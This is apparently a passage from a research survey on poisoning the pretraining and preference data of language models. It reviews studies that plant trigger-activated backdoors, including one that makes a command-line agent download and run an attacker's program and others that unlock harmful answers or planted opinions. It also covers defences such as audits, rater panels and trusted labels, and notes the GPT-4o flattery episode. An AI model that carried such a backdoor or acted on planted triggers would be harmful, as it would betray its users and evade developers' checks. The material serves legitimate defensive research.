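Souly and colleagues left open whether backdoors from pretraining persist after a developer turns the model into a product. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested this with agents that run commands on a user's computer. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned. The backdoor makes the agent download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appears.

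All later training was clean and consisted of fine-tuning on example conversations, then direct preference optimisation on human preference labels about safety, then reinforcement learning on command-line tasks that a program can check. For the 4B model and a trigger that occurs in ordinary file paths, the backdoor's success rate was 92.0% after the first stage, 91.3% after the second and 92.7% after the third. The honest preference labels barely changed the backdoor, presumably because they contained no examples of the trigger. With a rare string as the trigger, the final rate was only 10.5%.

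These rates count a prompt as a success if at least one of 32 attempts runs the attacker's command. A rate of 92.7% therefore implies only that at least about 8% of single attempts succeed. The measure suits an attacker who gets many chances, but it may overstate how reliably the backdoor works on a single attempt.

With the ordinary trigger, the rate at which the poisoned agents ran the command rose with model size, from 13.1% at 0.6B parameters to 51.9% at 1.7B and 92.7% at 4B. Without the trigger, they ran it in at most 0.06% of samples, and they scored within a point of clean models on general tests. Ordinary quality tests would therefore have given the developer no warning.

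The backdoor became much weaker with less poison. In single runs of the 4B model with the rare string, the final success rate fell from 20.0% when 0.1% of the corpus was poisoned to 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Even the smallest share amounted to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models output gibberish. Hu and colleagues kept the corpus at 100 billion tokens, so the share and the number of poisoned documents fell together, and we can't tell from their results which of the two matters for agents. It is also unclear whether the trend with model size continues beyond 4B.

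### When the worst outcomes matter most

A developer who cares about rare disasters can measure them directly instead of averaging over all outcomes. Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, use the conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), the average reward over the worst share α of outcomes. (This α is unrelated to the α in the weighting formula for uncertain comparisons.) If α is 5%, only the worst 5% of outcomes count, and at 100%, CVaR is the ordinary average.

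Their algorithm uses the same uncertainty weighting as that of Di and colleagues. A strong adversary may flip up to C labels, and the agent receives one label per round over T rounds. Leaving out smaller terms, the regret is at most

Õ((d/κ)·√(T/α) + dC/(κα))

At α = 5%, the first term, from ordinary learning, is about 4.5 times as large as for the average reward, and the corruption term is 20 times as large. The corruption term grows more because the CVaR can be written as a weighted average whose weights average 1 but can reach 1/α on bad outcomes. Ordinary learning errors are spread over many outcomes, but an attacker can concentrate errors on the outcomes with the highest weight.

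This is an upper bound on the regret of one algorithm, so it doesn't prove that every algorithm must lose that much. But the slice calculation shows how the factor can arise. Suppose all outputs are equally good until an attacker makes 1% of them worse by 3 points each. The average reward falls by 0.03. The average over the worst 5% falls by 0.6, which is 20 times as much, and the average over the worst 1% falls by 3.

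Ni and Lai tested the method in a small simulation with two reward features, 6,000 rounds and α = 20%. With 20 flipped labels and known dynamics, their algorithm had a regret of about 2,600 to 2,700 across four attacks, compared with 5,400 to 5,500 for a version without weights. A method that ignored corruption sometimes did better than both robust methods, although with 80 flips its range of plausible rewards no longer contained the true one. The simulation supports using weights but is weak evidence about language models.

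### Assumptions that favour the defender

The theory allows a powerful attacker, but it also assumes much that a developer doesn't have. Ni and Lai's theorem, for example, gives the learner a list of known features, the exact preference curve, an upper limit on the number of flips and uncorrupted observations of everything except the labels. Several of these assumptions are common in the literature:

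- The true reward is a weighted sum of known features. If no feature detects the trigger, a reward of this form can't treat prompts with the trigger differently, so the assumption rules out backdoors from the start. A neural network can learn such a feature from the poisoned data.
- The learner knows the link function, the curve that turns reward differences into preferences. Suppose honest raters follow the Bradley–Terry formula but answer at random 10% of the time. A true lead of 3 points then gives a recorded preference of about 91% instead of 95%, and a developer who fits the plain formula infers a lead of only 2.3. More labels don't remove this error, even though nobody is attacking.
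- The attacker corrupts only one stage of training. The preference theorems start from honest features and an honest initial model. In Hu and colleagues' experiment, the preference labels were clean and the damage came from pretraining, so the corruption budget for labels was zero.

The protection from a larger penalty τ also depends on the last assumption, because a new model that stays close to the old one keeps any backdoor the old one had.

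### Applying the theorems slice by slice

The theorems can also be applied to part of a dataset. A developer who cares about medical advice can apply them to the medical comparisons alone, replacing ε with the local share η and N with the size of the slice. In the example of 500 flips among 1,000 comparisons, the theorem for a single pair then correctly predicts that the labels are useless. But the developer has to know η for each slice.

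A developer who knows only ε must assume that the attacker may put all the false labels into the slice. To keep η at or below 10% in a slice that makes up 0.1% of the data, ε must be at most 0.01%. In a dataset of 100,000 comparisons, that allows at most ten false labels in total.

Standard training also doesn't keep slices separate. Hu, Peale and Shen (2024), in *Multigroup Robustness*, give an example in which half of the inputs are labeled 0 and half are labeled 1, and the learner can choose only "always 0" or "always 1". It picks whichever label is more common. If there are 5,001 zeros and 4,999 ones, flipping two zeros to ones reverses the prediction for every input, including those in groups whose data the attacker never touched.

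They define a learner as multigroup robust if corruption outside a group can hardly affect the group. Suppose the attacker only flips labels. For every group on a list, the change in the average prediction, multiplied by the group's share s of the inputs, must be at most the number of flips inside the group divided by the size of the dataset, plus a small error term. Dividing by s gives a more readable form:

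change in the group's average prediction ≤ η + (error term)/s

Hu, Peale and Shen also provide a correction that a developer can apply to any model after training. In tests on census data, it protected the groups without reducing accuracy.

This is close to what the reply needs, but the guarantee weakens as groups get smaller. With an error term of 0.1%, the extra allowance is one percentage point for a group with 10% of the inputs, but 100 points for a group with 0.1% of them, so for the smaller group the guarantee rules nothing out. The result also limits only the group's average prediction, so an attacker could raise some predictions in the group and lower others by the same amount. And it covers yes-or-no labels, so it would need to be extended to comparisons between outputs.

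The developer must also name the groups in advance. That is possible for medicines, languages or types of customer, but not for a trigger that only the attacker knows. Even if the developer guessed the trigger, all the data containing it would be malicious, so η would be 100% for that group and the guarantee would allow any change. The bound would improve only after honest raters labelled prompts containing the trigger.

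## What experiments with poisoned preference data have found

Researchers have tested both views by poisoning preference data and training models on it. If worst-case models are too pessimistic, corrupting a small share ε of the data should do little harm. If they are too optimistic, it should do little harm on average but a lot on whatever the attacker targets. The error floor gives a scale for judging the harm: for a single pair of outputs, the hidden lead was 0.02 at a 0.5% share and 0.41 at 10%, so damage in proportion to ε would be hard to notice at 0.5% and moderate at 10%.

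### What the attackers could change

Some attackers can only flip the labels on existing comparisons. Jian and Yang (2026), in *TPO*, flipped 10% to 40% of the labels, trained a small Llama model with DPO, and measured how often it agreed with honest labels. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, gave the attacker access to the whole dataset and calculated which flips would move a model closest to a chosen target. They used a simple model that has fixed text features and doesn't write text, as in their tests of defences.

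A rater who also writes the prompts can plant a trigger. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, simulated this on a public Anthropic dataset in which the same worker wrote each prompt and ranked its two answers. Their attacker adds a secret word to some prompts and marks the harmful answer as better, so that the word later unlocks harmful answers to any request. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?*, ran the same attack on DPO and also tried flipping preference labels without a trigger. Dutta, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *GREAT*, replaced the secret word with angry phrasing, so that the backdoor would activate for angry users making violent requests, whatever words they chose.

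Someone who publishes a dataset can write the answers as well as label them. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues added 2,000 of their own pairs to Anthropic's data to influence the sentiment of the model's answers. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), Wu, Hong and colleagues wrote pairs in which the preferred answer expresses a negative opinion of AI that the user didn't ask for. Any prompt about AI can act as the trigger.

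In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks whether each answer is right, so there are no preference labels to flip. In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) poisoned this kind of training through the prompts alone. They added 200 tasks in which the model can earn the reward for a correct answer only if it also complies with a harmful request. The checking program works as intended throughout, so the corruption budget C for labels is zero.

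| Study | Training stage | Attacker's powers | Corrupted share | Models | Effect | Cost to normal performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr, 2023 | Reward model, then reinforcement learning | Writes prompts and labels them | 0.5% for the reward model, about 5% for the finished model | Llama 2, 7B and 13B | At 0.5%, reward model's accuracy with the trigger fell from 75% to 44% | Accuracy without the trigger held up to 10% |
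| *Best-of-Venom*, 2024 | Imitation of example answers, reward model | Adds its own pairs | 4.6% of pairs, 2.3% of example answers | – | – | – |
| Pathmanathan and colleagues, 2024 | DPO | Flips labels, with or without a trigger | 0.5% with a trigger, 25% without | Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma, 7B | Harm rating of 3.42 out of 5 at 0.5% | – |
| Dutta and colleagues, 2025 | DPO; also reward model and reinforcement learning | Adds angry phrases to prompts and flips labels | 1% and 10% | Six models, 1B to 8B | 72% and 86% harmful answers to new angry requests (8B model) | 24% and 28% harmful answers to normal prompts |
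| Guo and colleagues, 2026 | Reinforcement learning with checked answers | Writes prompts only | About 2% | Five models, 3B to 14B | 69% harmful answers with the trigger, against 15% after clean training | Task scores within 1.4 points of clean training |
| Yang and colleagues, 2026 | DPO | Sees all the data and flips labels | 14% (7 of 50) | Simple model on text features | Model ended up almost exactly at the attacker's target | – |
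| Jian and Yang, 2026 | DPO | Flips labels at random or on the clearest pairs | 10% to 40% | Llama 3.2, 1B | Agreement with honest labels fell as the share rose | Same as the effect |
| Wu and colleagues, 2026 | DPO | Writes prompts, answers and labels | 10% | Pythia 2.8B, Qwen2.5 7B | Planted opinion in 30% and 7% of new answers, up from 1% | Helpfulness score rose by 1 and 18 points |

### Random and chosen flips

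Pathmanathan and colleagues compared poisoning randomly picked pairs with poisoning the pairs that have the most influence on training. To find the influential pairs, they first trained a model on clean data and looked for the labels it agreed with most strongly. They then had GPT-4 rate, from 1 to 5, how harmful the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers were when the prompt contained the trigger. The table shows the ratings after five passes through the data.

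| Share poisoned | Random pairs | Chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.30 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 2.26 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 2.20 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 3.43 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 4.32 |

Poisoning a selected 0.5% of the pairs, about 212, did as much harm as poisoning a random 4%. The eightfold difference is rough, because the harm rating for random pairs fell when the poisoned share rose from 4% to 5%, which suggests a good deal of noise. A reward model trained on clean labels also gave a somewhat lower score for the selected 0.5% than for the random 4% (2.46 against 3.02). At 0.1%, about 43 pairs, selecting the pairs instead of picking them at random made no difference.

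Without a trigger, choosing which pairs to corrupt only halved the number of flips needed. In Mistral 7B, flipping 25% of the labels, on pairs the attacker chose, did about as much harm as flipping 50% at random. The two-world argument predicts roughly this, because random flips erase a preference only at 50%, while chosen flips only have to cancel the honest majority. Rando and Tramèr's clean reward model agreed with about 73% of held-out labels from the same dataset. If an attacker flipped 25% of all labels, all of them labels the model agreed with, agreement would fall to about 48%, which is about chance. General harm was therefore about as large as a floor proportional to ε suggests.

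The theory of optimised flips supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues prove that in their simple model each flip changes the training gradient by a fixed amount, whatever the model has learned so far. To reach a target, the attacker's flips must together cancel the honest labels' pull away from it, so the attacker needs at least as many flips as the size of that pull divided by the largest change one flip can cause. Since every honest comparison adds to the pull, doubling the dataset roughly doubles the flips needed.

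In Yang and colleagues' experiment on Stanford Human Preferences, flipping 7 of 50 labels moved the model 0.224 away from the one trained on honest labels and left it 0.012 from the target. These distances are sums of the absolute changes in output probabilities. If they are averages per prompt, about 11% of the probability moved to other outputs, in line with the 14% of labels flipped. But the researchers built the target from a known set of seven flips, so a successful attack was certain to exist. They also derive conditions under which no set of K flips can reach a given target.

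Random label flips and flips chosen by an attacker also call for different defences. In Jian and Yang's test, rDPO, which corrects for an assumed rate of random flips, did best when the flips were random. When the attacker flipped the pairs with the widest reward gaps, Jian and Yang's own method did best at the higher corruption rates. It assumes that a fraction ρ of the labels may be wrong, and stops rewarding the model for increasing its preference once its margin reaches log((1 − ρ)/ρ), which is 2.2 when ρ is 10%. Every method got worse as the share of false labels rose.

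Few real attackers could choose their flips this well. Pathmanathan and colleagues' attacker needs the whole dataset and a cleanly trained copy of the model, and the most influential pairs differ between models. Mistral and Gemma shared 22% of their top 0.5%, and Llama 2 shared almost none with either. A hired rater sees only their own items, and someone who edits a public dataset would have to guess which model a developer will train on it. A wrong guess matters less in Guo and colleagues' attack on checked rewards, because the backdoor also worked in Qwen and Mistral models when the poisoned tasks were selected using Llama 3 models.

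### General damage and triggered behaviour

Corrupting the same share of preference data does far more harm when the corrupted pairs contain a trigger. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests on Mistral 7B, randomly picked pairs with a trigger did more harm than deliberately selected pairs without one. Across their experiments, corrupting 0.5% of the data was enough to make Llama 2 noticeably harmful when the trigger appeared, while causing general harm took 25% or more. That is about a fiftyfold gap, though the models and measures differ.

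Rando and Tramèr measured a reward model's accuracy as the percentage of test conversations in which it scored the safe answer above the harmful one. Without the trigger, accuracy stayed level even with 10% of the data poisoned. With the trigger, it fell from 75% to 44% with 0.5% of the data poisoned and to about 30% with 4%, and poisoning more than that changed little. A reward model that completely reversed its rankings would score about 25%, so poisoning 4% of the data caused most of the possible drop. The attack worked about equally well with seven different triggers, one of them a single character.

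If the floor were proportional to ε, the change at 0.5% would have been too small to measure. That proportionality fails here because, as with the earlier backdoors, the local share η is 100% for prompts with the trigger. Once such attacks work, their effect also doesn't grow in proportion to ε. In Dutta and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B, poisoning ten times as much data raised the rate of harmful answers to new angry requests only from 72% to 86%, and the rate for normal prompts from 24% to 28%.

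Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the number of poisoned items matters more than their share, as in the pretraining experiments. They trained some models on the 200 poisoned tasks alone and others on the same tasks mixed with 8,000 to 13,000 clean ones. Adding clean tasks cut the poisoned share from 100% to about 2% but did not weaken the backdoor. Qwen2.5-3B, for instance, gave harmful answers to 73.5% of triggered requests without the clean maths tasks and 74.4% with them. Guo and colleagues describe the average loss of safety as 73%, but in their main table harmful answers rise by only 54 percentage points, from about 15% after clean training to 69% with the backdoor.

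Angry phrasing is a much broader trigger than a secret word. With 1% of the pairs poisoned, a Llama 3.1 8B model trained to respond to the secret word gave harmful answers to 48% of violent requests with unfamiliar angry phrases. The rate was 72% for a model whose poisoned pairs instead contained 100 varied angry phrases. That backdoor also worked on angry phrases about topics that weren't in the poisoned data. Ordinary users can therefore set off the behaviour themselves, without the attacker having to get a code word to each of them.

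#### When the model learns the preference but rarely acts on it

Wu and colleagues found much less damage than a high local share of poisoned pairs would allow. They took models that had already learned from example answers and trained them with one pass of DPO on data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned. The share of poisoned pairs in which the model gave the planted answer a higher probability than its alternative rose from 6.5% to 98.7% for Pythia and from 1.3% to 99.6% for Qwen. But on new prompts about AI, Pythia expressed the planted opinion only 30% of the time and Qwen 7%.

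They suggest that this happens because DPO trains the model on the relative likelihood of two answers. Suppose the planted answer starts out ten times less likely than its alternative and ends up ten times more likely. The model may have done this mostly by making the alternative less likely. Both answers can then remain less likely than a third answer outside the pair, which the model will usually write.

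When models imitate poisoned examples directly, the attacker raises the probability of the planted answer itself. In Wu and colleagues' main experiments, which trained models this way, backdoors worked on 82% to 100% of new triggered inputs. With 10% poisoned data and AI as the trigger topic, the rate was above 99% when models labeled the sentiment of tweets. That task is much easier to poison than free conversation because the model only has to produce one of three labels. Wu and colleagues trained each model only once, so part of the difference between Pythia and Qwen could be chance.

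### Reward models and DPO

In Rando and Tramèr's experiments, poisoning about 0.5% of the labels was enough to corrupt the reward model, but about 5% had to be poisoned for the backdoor to survive reinforcement learning in models of up to 13 billion parameters. If 200 raters share the work equally, as in the earlier example, those shares correspond to one malicious rater and ten. The backdoor survived with a smaller share when training lasted longer or the attacker aimed at a single harmful topic, such as murder.

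The extra protection comes from reinforcement learning, where the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores those instead of the ones the attacker labeled. A poisoned reward model can only encourage harmful answers that the language model writes, and a model with some safety training rarely writes them. Rando and Tramèr's attack also assumes that the developer reuses the raters' prompts at this stage. If the developer drew new prompts from elsewhere, the trigger would never appear during reinforcement learning.

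DPO has no such intermediate step, and Pathmanathan and colleagues conclude that it is much easier to poison. They contrast the 0.5% that DPO needed with the 4% or more in Rando and Tramèr's work, but the 0.5% refers to deliberately selected pairs and the 4% to random ones. With random pairs, DPO also needed about 4%. Their argument therefore depends on selection helping an attacker more against DPO than against a reward model. Rando and Tramèr's results give that some support, since poisoning the most harmful conversations in the dataset corrupted the reward model hardly any faster than poisoning random ones.

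Dutta and colleagues tested both routes on the same model, Gemma-2B. For the reward-model route they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the standard reinforcement learning algorithm for this purpose. The table shows the rate of harmful answers, using angry phrases that weren't in the training data and the secret word itself.

| Trigger | Share poisoned | DPO | Reward model and PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
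| New angry phrases | 1% | 61.7% | 57.3% |
| New angry phrases | 10% | 76.0% | 69.2% |
| Secret word | 1% | 67.5% | 62.5% |
| Secret word | 10% | 68.0% | 70.1% |

The reward-model method was safer in three of the four cases, but only by 4 to 7 points, far from a tenfold difference in the poison needed. The poisoned data also went into the earlier stage in which the model imitates example answers. The model may therefore have learned part of the backdoor before either method began, which would make the two methods look more alike. Rando and Tramèr also poisoned that stage, for simplicity, though they report that their attack works without doing so.

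On triggered prompts, poisoning did more harm through both routes than a lower bound proportional to ε suggests, but neither route turned every corrupted preference into behaviour. With a separate reward model, some of the effect is lost between the reward model and the policy, so a developer who checks only the reward model could overestimate the harm to the finished model. With DPO, some is lost between ranking two answers and writing a new one, so a developer can't tell from the model's preferences on training pairs how often it will act on them.

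The harm also depended on ordinary training settings. In Pathmanathan and colleagues' tests of DPO, it grew with each additional pass through the data. It also grew when they lowered the penalty for moving away from the old model, as the earlier calculation with τ would suggest.

### Feedback outside the laboratory

In all eight studies, the researchers made the poisoned data themselves, so the results don't show how often real raters or users try to poison a model. None of the experiments used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that chat services collect. The closest were the experiments on Stanford Human Preferences, a dataset whose labels come from Reddit votes. The researchers altered the finished dataset and didn't try to shift the votes. To flip a label by voting, an attacker would need enough votes to change which reply scored higher.

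A user who writes a prompt and then rates the answer has much the same powers as Rando and Tramèr's attacker. A large service collects far more ratings than the 42,537 comparisons in their dataset, so a few accounts would control a tiny share. That protects the service only if an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned ratings rather than their number. Guo and colleagues' results suggest that the number matters, but their training used checked answers, not ratings. Rando and Tramèr used the same dataset as Pathmanathan and colleagues, so neither team's experiments can settle whether 212 poisoned labels would still be enough among a million.

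User ratings probably contributed to the flattery in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. No attacker is known to have been involved, so the case is evidence that ratings can change a production model, but not that malicious ratings have done so. The flattery was also easy to notice because it appeared in ordinary conversations, which a backdoor like Rando and Tramèr's would have left unchanged.

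## Whether a developer can measure or reduce the malicious share

The error floor shrinks as the malicious share ε falls, and so does the extra error from guarding against an unknown number of false labels. A developer can't determine ε from the labels alone, but can use outside evidence to put an upper limit on it. A developer who decides who labels what can also make the same malicious raters less effective.

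### Auditing a random sample

In an audit, the developer draws n labels at random after the raters have submitted them, and a trusted reviewer checks each one. If a share ε of the dataset is malicious, the probability that the sample contains no malicious labels is (1 − ε)^n, which falls below 5% once ε is above about 3/n. A reviewer who finds nothing wrong in 300 labels can therefore be 95% confident that ε is below 1%. If the reviewer finds one malicious label, the 95% upper limit on ε rises to about 4.7/n.

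The table applies the rule to a dataset of 100,000 comparisons. The last column uses the earlier formula for the local share, η = ε/s.

| Labels audited, none malicious | Upper limit on ε | Malicious labels that could remain | Largest slice that could still be half false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 | 2% |
| 600 | 0.5% | 500 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 | 0.2% |
| 12,000 | 0.025% | 25 | 0.05% |

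Rando and Tramèr corrupted a reward model with a 0.5% share of poisoned labels. To rule out that share, a developer must audit about 600 comparisons and find none poisoned. If an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned labels rather than their share, the audit has to grow with the dataset. Ruling out 212 poisoned labels, the number that worked against DPO, takes about 600 audits in a dataset of 42,537 comparisons and about 14,000 in one of a million.

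A random audit limits the total share of false labels but reveals little about where they are. If an attacker has falsified every label in a slice that makes up 0.1% of the data, a random sample of 300 labels misses the slice completely 74% of the time. A developer who can name the slice can sample from it directly, and 30 clean labels then limit the local share η to 10%. A random audit of the whole dataset would need 30,000 clean labels to give the same assurance. A developer could check 100 named topics with 3,000 audits, but can't sample prompts that contain a trigger only the attacker knows.

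The 3/n rule also assumes that the reviewer recognises a malicious label. That is realistic when the label favours an answer recommending a lethal dose of a medicine, but not when both answers are decent. Wu (2026) notes in *Aligning to Illusions* that the researchers behind Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset agreed with their raters on only about 63% of comparisons. A reviewer who agrees with honest labels 63% of the time agrees with flipped ones 37% of the time, so if an attacker flips 1% of the labels, agreement falls by only 0.26 percentage points. Detecting this drop would take about 130,000 audits, even if the developer knew the honest rate exactly.

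Auditing each rater separately is much more efficient. Suppose one of 200 raters flips every label, and a reviewer checks 100 labels from each rater, or 20,000 in total. The reviewer should agree with about 63 of an honest rater's labels and 37 of the malicious rater's. If the developer investigates every rater with fewer than 50 matches, it will catch the malicious rater more than 99% of the time and wrongly flag about one honest rater in 400. But a rater who supplies 2,500 labels and flips only the 50 about one topic would look almost exactly like an honest rater in this audit.

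A developer can also use an audit to decide how strong a defence should be. The trimming method of Yang, Xu and Lai assumes that the defender has no clean data and knows only an upper limit K on the number of flips. It removes K pairs even if nobody has flipped anything, which can cause a bias at most proportional to K divided by the size of the dataset. For 160,000 comparisons, 300 clean audits justify K = 1,600, and 12,000 justify K = 40, which lowers the limit on the bias by a factor of 40. An audit can likewise help set the tolerance threshold C̄ in online learning, where too high a value raises the regret bound.

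### Testing the trained reward model

Developers already measure how often a reward model agrees with held-out labels, and a visible fall in this accuracy might reveal corrupt training labels. Wu tested this by swapping the preferred and rejected answers in a random 10% to 50% of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training comparisons. He trained two kinds of reward model, with 86 million and 2 billion parameters, and repeated each run with several random seeds. He compared the models on the same 8,552 test pairs, whose labels he left unchanged.

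The table gives the results for the smaller model.

| Labels swapped | Drop in accuracy (percentage points) | Detection rate, comparing two models | Detected by comparing groups of five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 | 64% | Yes |
| 20% | 2.5 | 100% | Yes |
| 30% | 4.5 | 100% | Yes |
| 50% | 17.4 | 100% | Yes |

McNemar's test, which compares two models, counts the pairs that only the first model ranks correctly and the pairs that only the second does. If the models are equally good, the two counts should be about equal. The test can reveal a difference even when overall accuracy changes little, because the models may disagree on many pairs. At 10% corruption, the model changed its ranking of 11% of the test pairs, although its accuracy fell by less than a point. The test on groups of models checks whether five models trained on one dataset differ from five trained on another by more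 than chance would explain.

Wu notes that these tests need several trained models or a reference known to be clean, which a developer normally doesn't have. They also show only that two datasets differ, not that either contains malicious labels. The smallest share he tested was 10%, twenty times the share that corrupted Rando and Tramèr's reward model. If the drop in accuracy is proportional to the corrupted share, randomly flipping 0.5% of the labels would lower accuracy by about 0.05 percentage points. That is a tenth of the sampling error on 8,552 pairs, and a backdoor would be even harder to detect.

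The effect also depended on which pairs were swapped. When Wu swapped the 30% of pairs with the largest difference in reward, the smaller model changed its ranking of 23% of the test pairs, close to the 20% for random swaps. When Wu swapped the 30% with the smallest difference, the model changed its ranking of 40%. False labels were therefore most damaging on close calls, where a reviewer's disagreement is also the weakest evidence of malice.

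The reward model's own scores are no better as a warning. Wu generated 64 answers to each of 200 prompts and used each reward model to select the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large subsets. The top score rose with subset size for every model, including one trained on 50% swapped labels. But when the model trained on unswapped labels scored the answers selected by the 50% model, they were no better than random ones.

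A developer might also ask raters to confirm their recorded choices, in case someone has altered them. Wu showed 50 online workers answers they had rejected as if they had chosen them, and asked them to justify the choices. The workers failed to notice the swap in 91% of 200 cases. The page showed only one answer, so raters who see both might notice more often.

People find some large errors by reading the data. Wu recounts that a scoring bug in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, put the wrong answer first in nearly half of the examples. Someone found the bug by manual inspection months after the dataset's release.

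### Asking several raters

A developer can try to outvote malicious raters without identifying them. If five raters label every comparison and the developer keeps the majority's choice, an attacker needs three of the five. When 5% of raters are malicious and the developer assigns raters at random, malicious raters form a majority in 0.12% of comparisons. The labels cost five times as much, or $500,000 instead of $100,000 for 100,000 comparisons at a dollar per label.

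A malicious minority can still change the result of a vote when honest raters disagree. Suppose honest raters pick the better output 60% of the time and malicious raters always pick the worse one. A majority of five honest raters picks the better output 68% of the time. If one of the five is malicious, at least three of the four honest raters must pick the better output, and the chance falls to 48%. The table shows how often the recorded choice is the better output.

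| Honest preference | One rater, 5% of the pool malicious | Five honest raters | Five raters, 5% of the pool malicious | Five raters, exactly one malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 57.0% | 68.3% | 63.0% | 47.5% |
| 75% | 71.3% | 89.6% | 85.3% | 73.8% |
| 90% | 85.5% | 99.1% | 97.6% | 94.8% |

When the honest preference is clear, the vote removes most of the damage. When it is close, malicious raters lower the panel's accuracy by about 5 points, compared with 3 for a single rater, although the panel still gets more comparisons right.

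Majority voting amplifies whichever side leads in the whole pool, so it can't remove the error floor. If honest raters prefer an output 52% of the time and 5% of the pool always votes against it, the output's expected vote share is 49.4%. A panel of 101 raters would pick it 45% of the time, compared with 66% if all were honest. Adding more raters would make the wrong result more likely.

Panels are more useful against backdoors, provided that raters don't label prompts they wrote themselves. Suppose 5% of the people who write 100,000 prompts are malicious and put a trigger in all of theirs. If they also label their own prompts, the dataset contains 5,000 poisoned comparisons. If instead five other raters label each prompt, and 5% of the rater pool is malicious, only about six of the 5,000 triggered prompts go to panels with a malicious majority. That is well below the 50 or more poisoned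 examples that Souly and colleagues needed in most of their fine-tuning tests on GPT-3.5-turbo. But if 20% of the writers and raters are malicious, about 1,200 of the 20,000 triggered prompts go to panels with a malicious majority.

#### When raters aren't independent

The figure of 0.12% is correct only if having one malicious rater on a panel doesn't make a second more likely. This fails if one person has many accounts and can choose which comparisons they label, since three accounts are enough to decide any vote. It also fails if a vendor sends all five copies of a comparison to the same office. If that happens in 10% of comparisons and 5% of offices are malicious, the rate of malicious majorities rises from 0.12% to about 0.6%. If it always happens, the rate is 5%, and paying for five raters gives no protection.

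Five copies of the same AI rater are just as dependent on each other. They share weights and instructions, so tampering with either affects every vote. Different AI models are better, but they may share weaknesses. Wu asked 15 language models to compare 200 pairs of answers, then calmly told each model that it had chosen the other answer. Nine accepted the false statement at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six accepted it 4% to 33% of the time.

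In another test, Wu named the model's choice correctly but urged the model to reconsider. Among the 13 models for which this test worked as planned, the median model changed its choice 91% of the time. An attacker who can place such text where AI raters will read it, perhaps inside one of the answers, might sway several models at once, though Wu didn't test that.

#### Repeating the same question in online learning

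Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*, prove a guarantee for repeated questions. Their learner compares each new output with a fixed reference output m times and estimates its reward from the share of comparisons it wins. The attacker can flip at most c answers for each output, a limit that applies to every output separately, unlike the total budget C. The learner raises each recorded win rate w to

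w + (1 − w) · c/(c + m)

Low win rates rise the most, so the learner keeps trying outputs that an attacker may have made look bad. The learner must know c. According to the paper, no method can withstand an attacker who can change every answer.

To estimate rewards to within an accuracy t, the theorem requires enough repetitions for ordinary noise and also

m ≥ 32c√d / (κt)

where d measures the complexity of the set of possible rewards and κ is the smallest slope of the preference curve. This limits the false share of answers, c/m, to κt/(32√d). With κ = 0.2, d = 100 and t = 0.1, the limit is 0.006%. If 1% of the answers were false, the guaranteed accuracy would be 16, on a scale where rewards run from 0 to 1. Repeated questions therefore help against an attacker who can flip a fixed number of answers, but not against one who controls a fixed share.

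The paper's experiment uses a simulated grid in which the right choice is to move right. Under the experiment's settings, the formulas require about 8 trillion answers per output and allow the attacker to flip about 5 million of them. The robust method chose the best action in 97.7% of 25 million trials, the same rate as the ordinary method without an attack. Yang, Lyu and colleagues don't report how the ordinary method performs against this limited attacker, so the experiment doesn't show how much the adjustment helps.

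Chat services often can't ask several raters the same question, because only one user sees each answer. Ni and Lai point out that their learner, which gets one comparison per round, can't remove a false label by asking again and has to rely on uncertainty weighting.

### Trusted data

A developer who can vouch for a small set of labels can use them to answer questions that it could not answer with any amount of untrusted data, such as which of the two worlds in the earlier example is real. The table gives the number of trusted labels needed for a 95% chance of choosing the better output when the attacker has hidden the largest lead that strong contamination can hide.

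| Corrupted share ε | Honest preference in the two worlds | Hidden lead | Trusted labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% or 40% | 0.41 | About 65 |
| 5% | 55% or 45% | 0.20 | About 270 |
| 1% | 51% or 49% | 0.04 | About 6,800 |
| 0.5% | 50.5% or 49.5% | 0.02 | About 27,000 |

The developer needs the fewest trusted labels where the attack does the most harm. When ε is small, the developer pays for thousands of trusted labels to recover a lead that hardly matters. These figures are for a single pair, and a developer can't afford that many for every pair, so most of the information still has to come from the untrusted labels.

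*Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) studies data in which only a share h is honest and the rest can be anything. If h is one half or less, an attacker can supply a whole false dataset that looks as plausible as the real one, so no method can guarantee a single right answer. List-decodable learning can still produce a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. It works because malicious data that resemble the honest data can bias the result only a little, while data that would bias it more form a separate group.

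The developer then needs trusted data only to pick from the list. Charikar and colleagues expect about log(m) trusted points to be enough for m candidates, ignoring constants. Preference labels are noisy, so the number needed depends on how much the candidates differ. If two reward models predict opposite 75–25 majorities for the same comparisons, nine trusted labels on those comparisons identify the right one with 95% probability. If they predict 51–49 and 49–51, reaching the same probability takes the 6,800 labels shown in the table.

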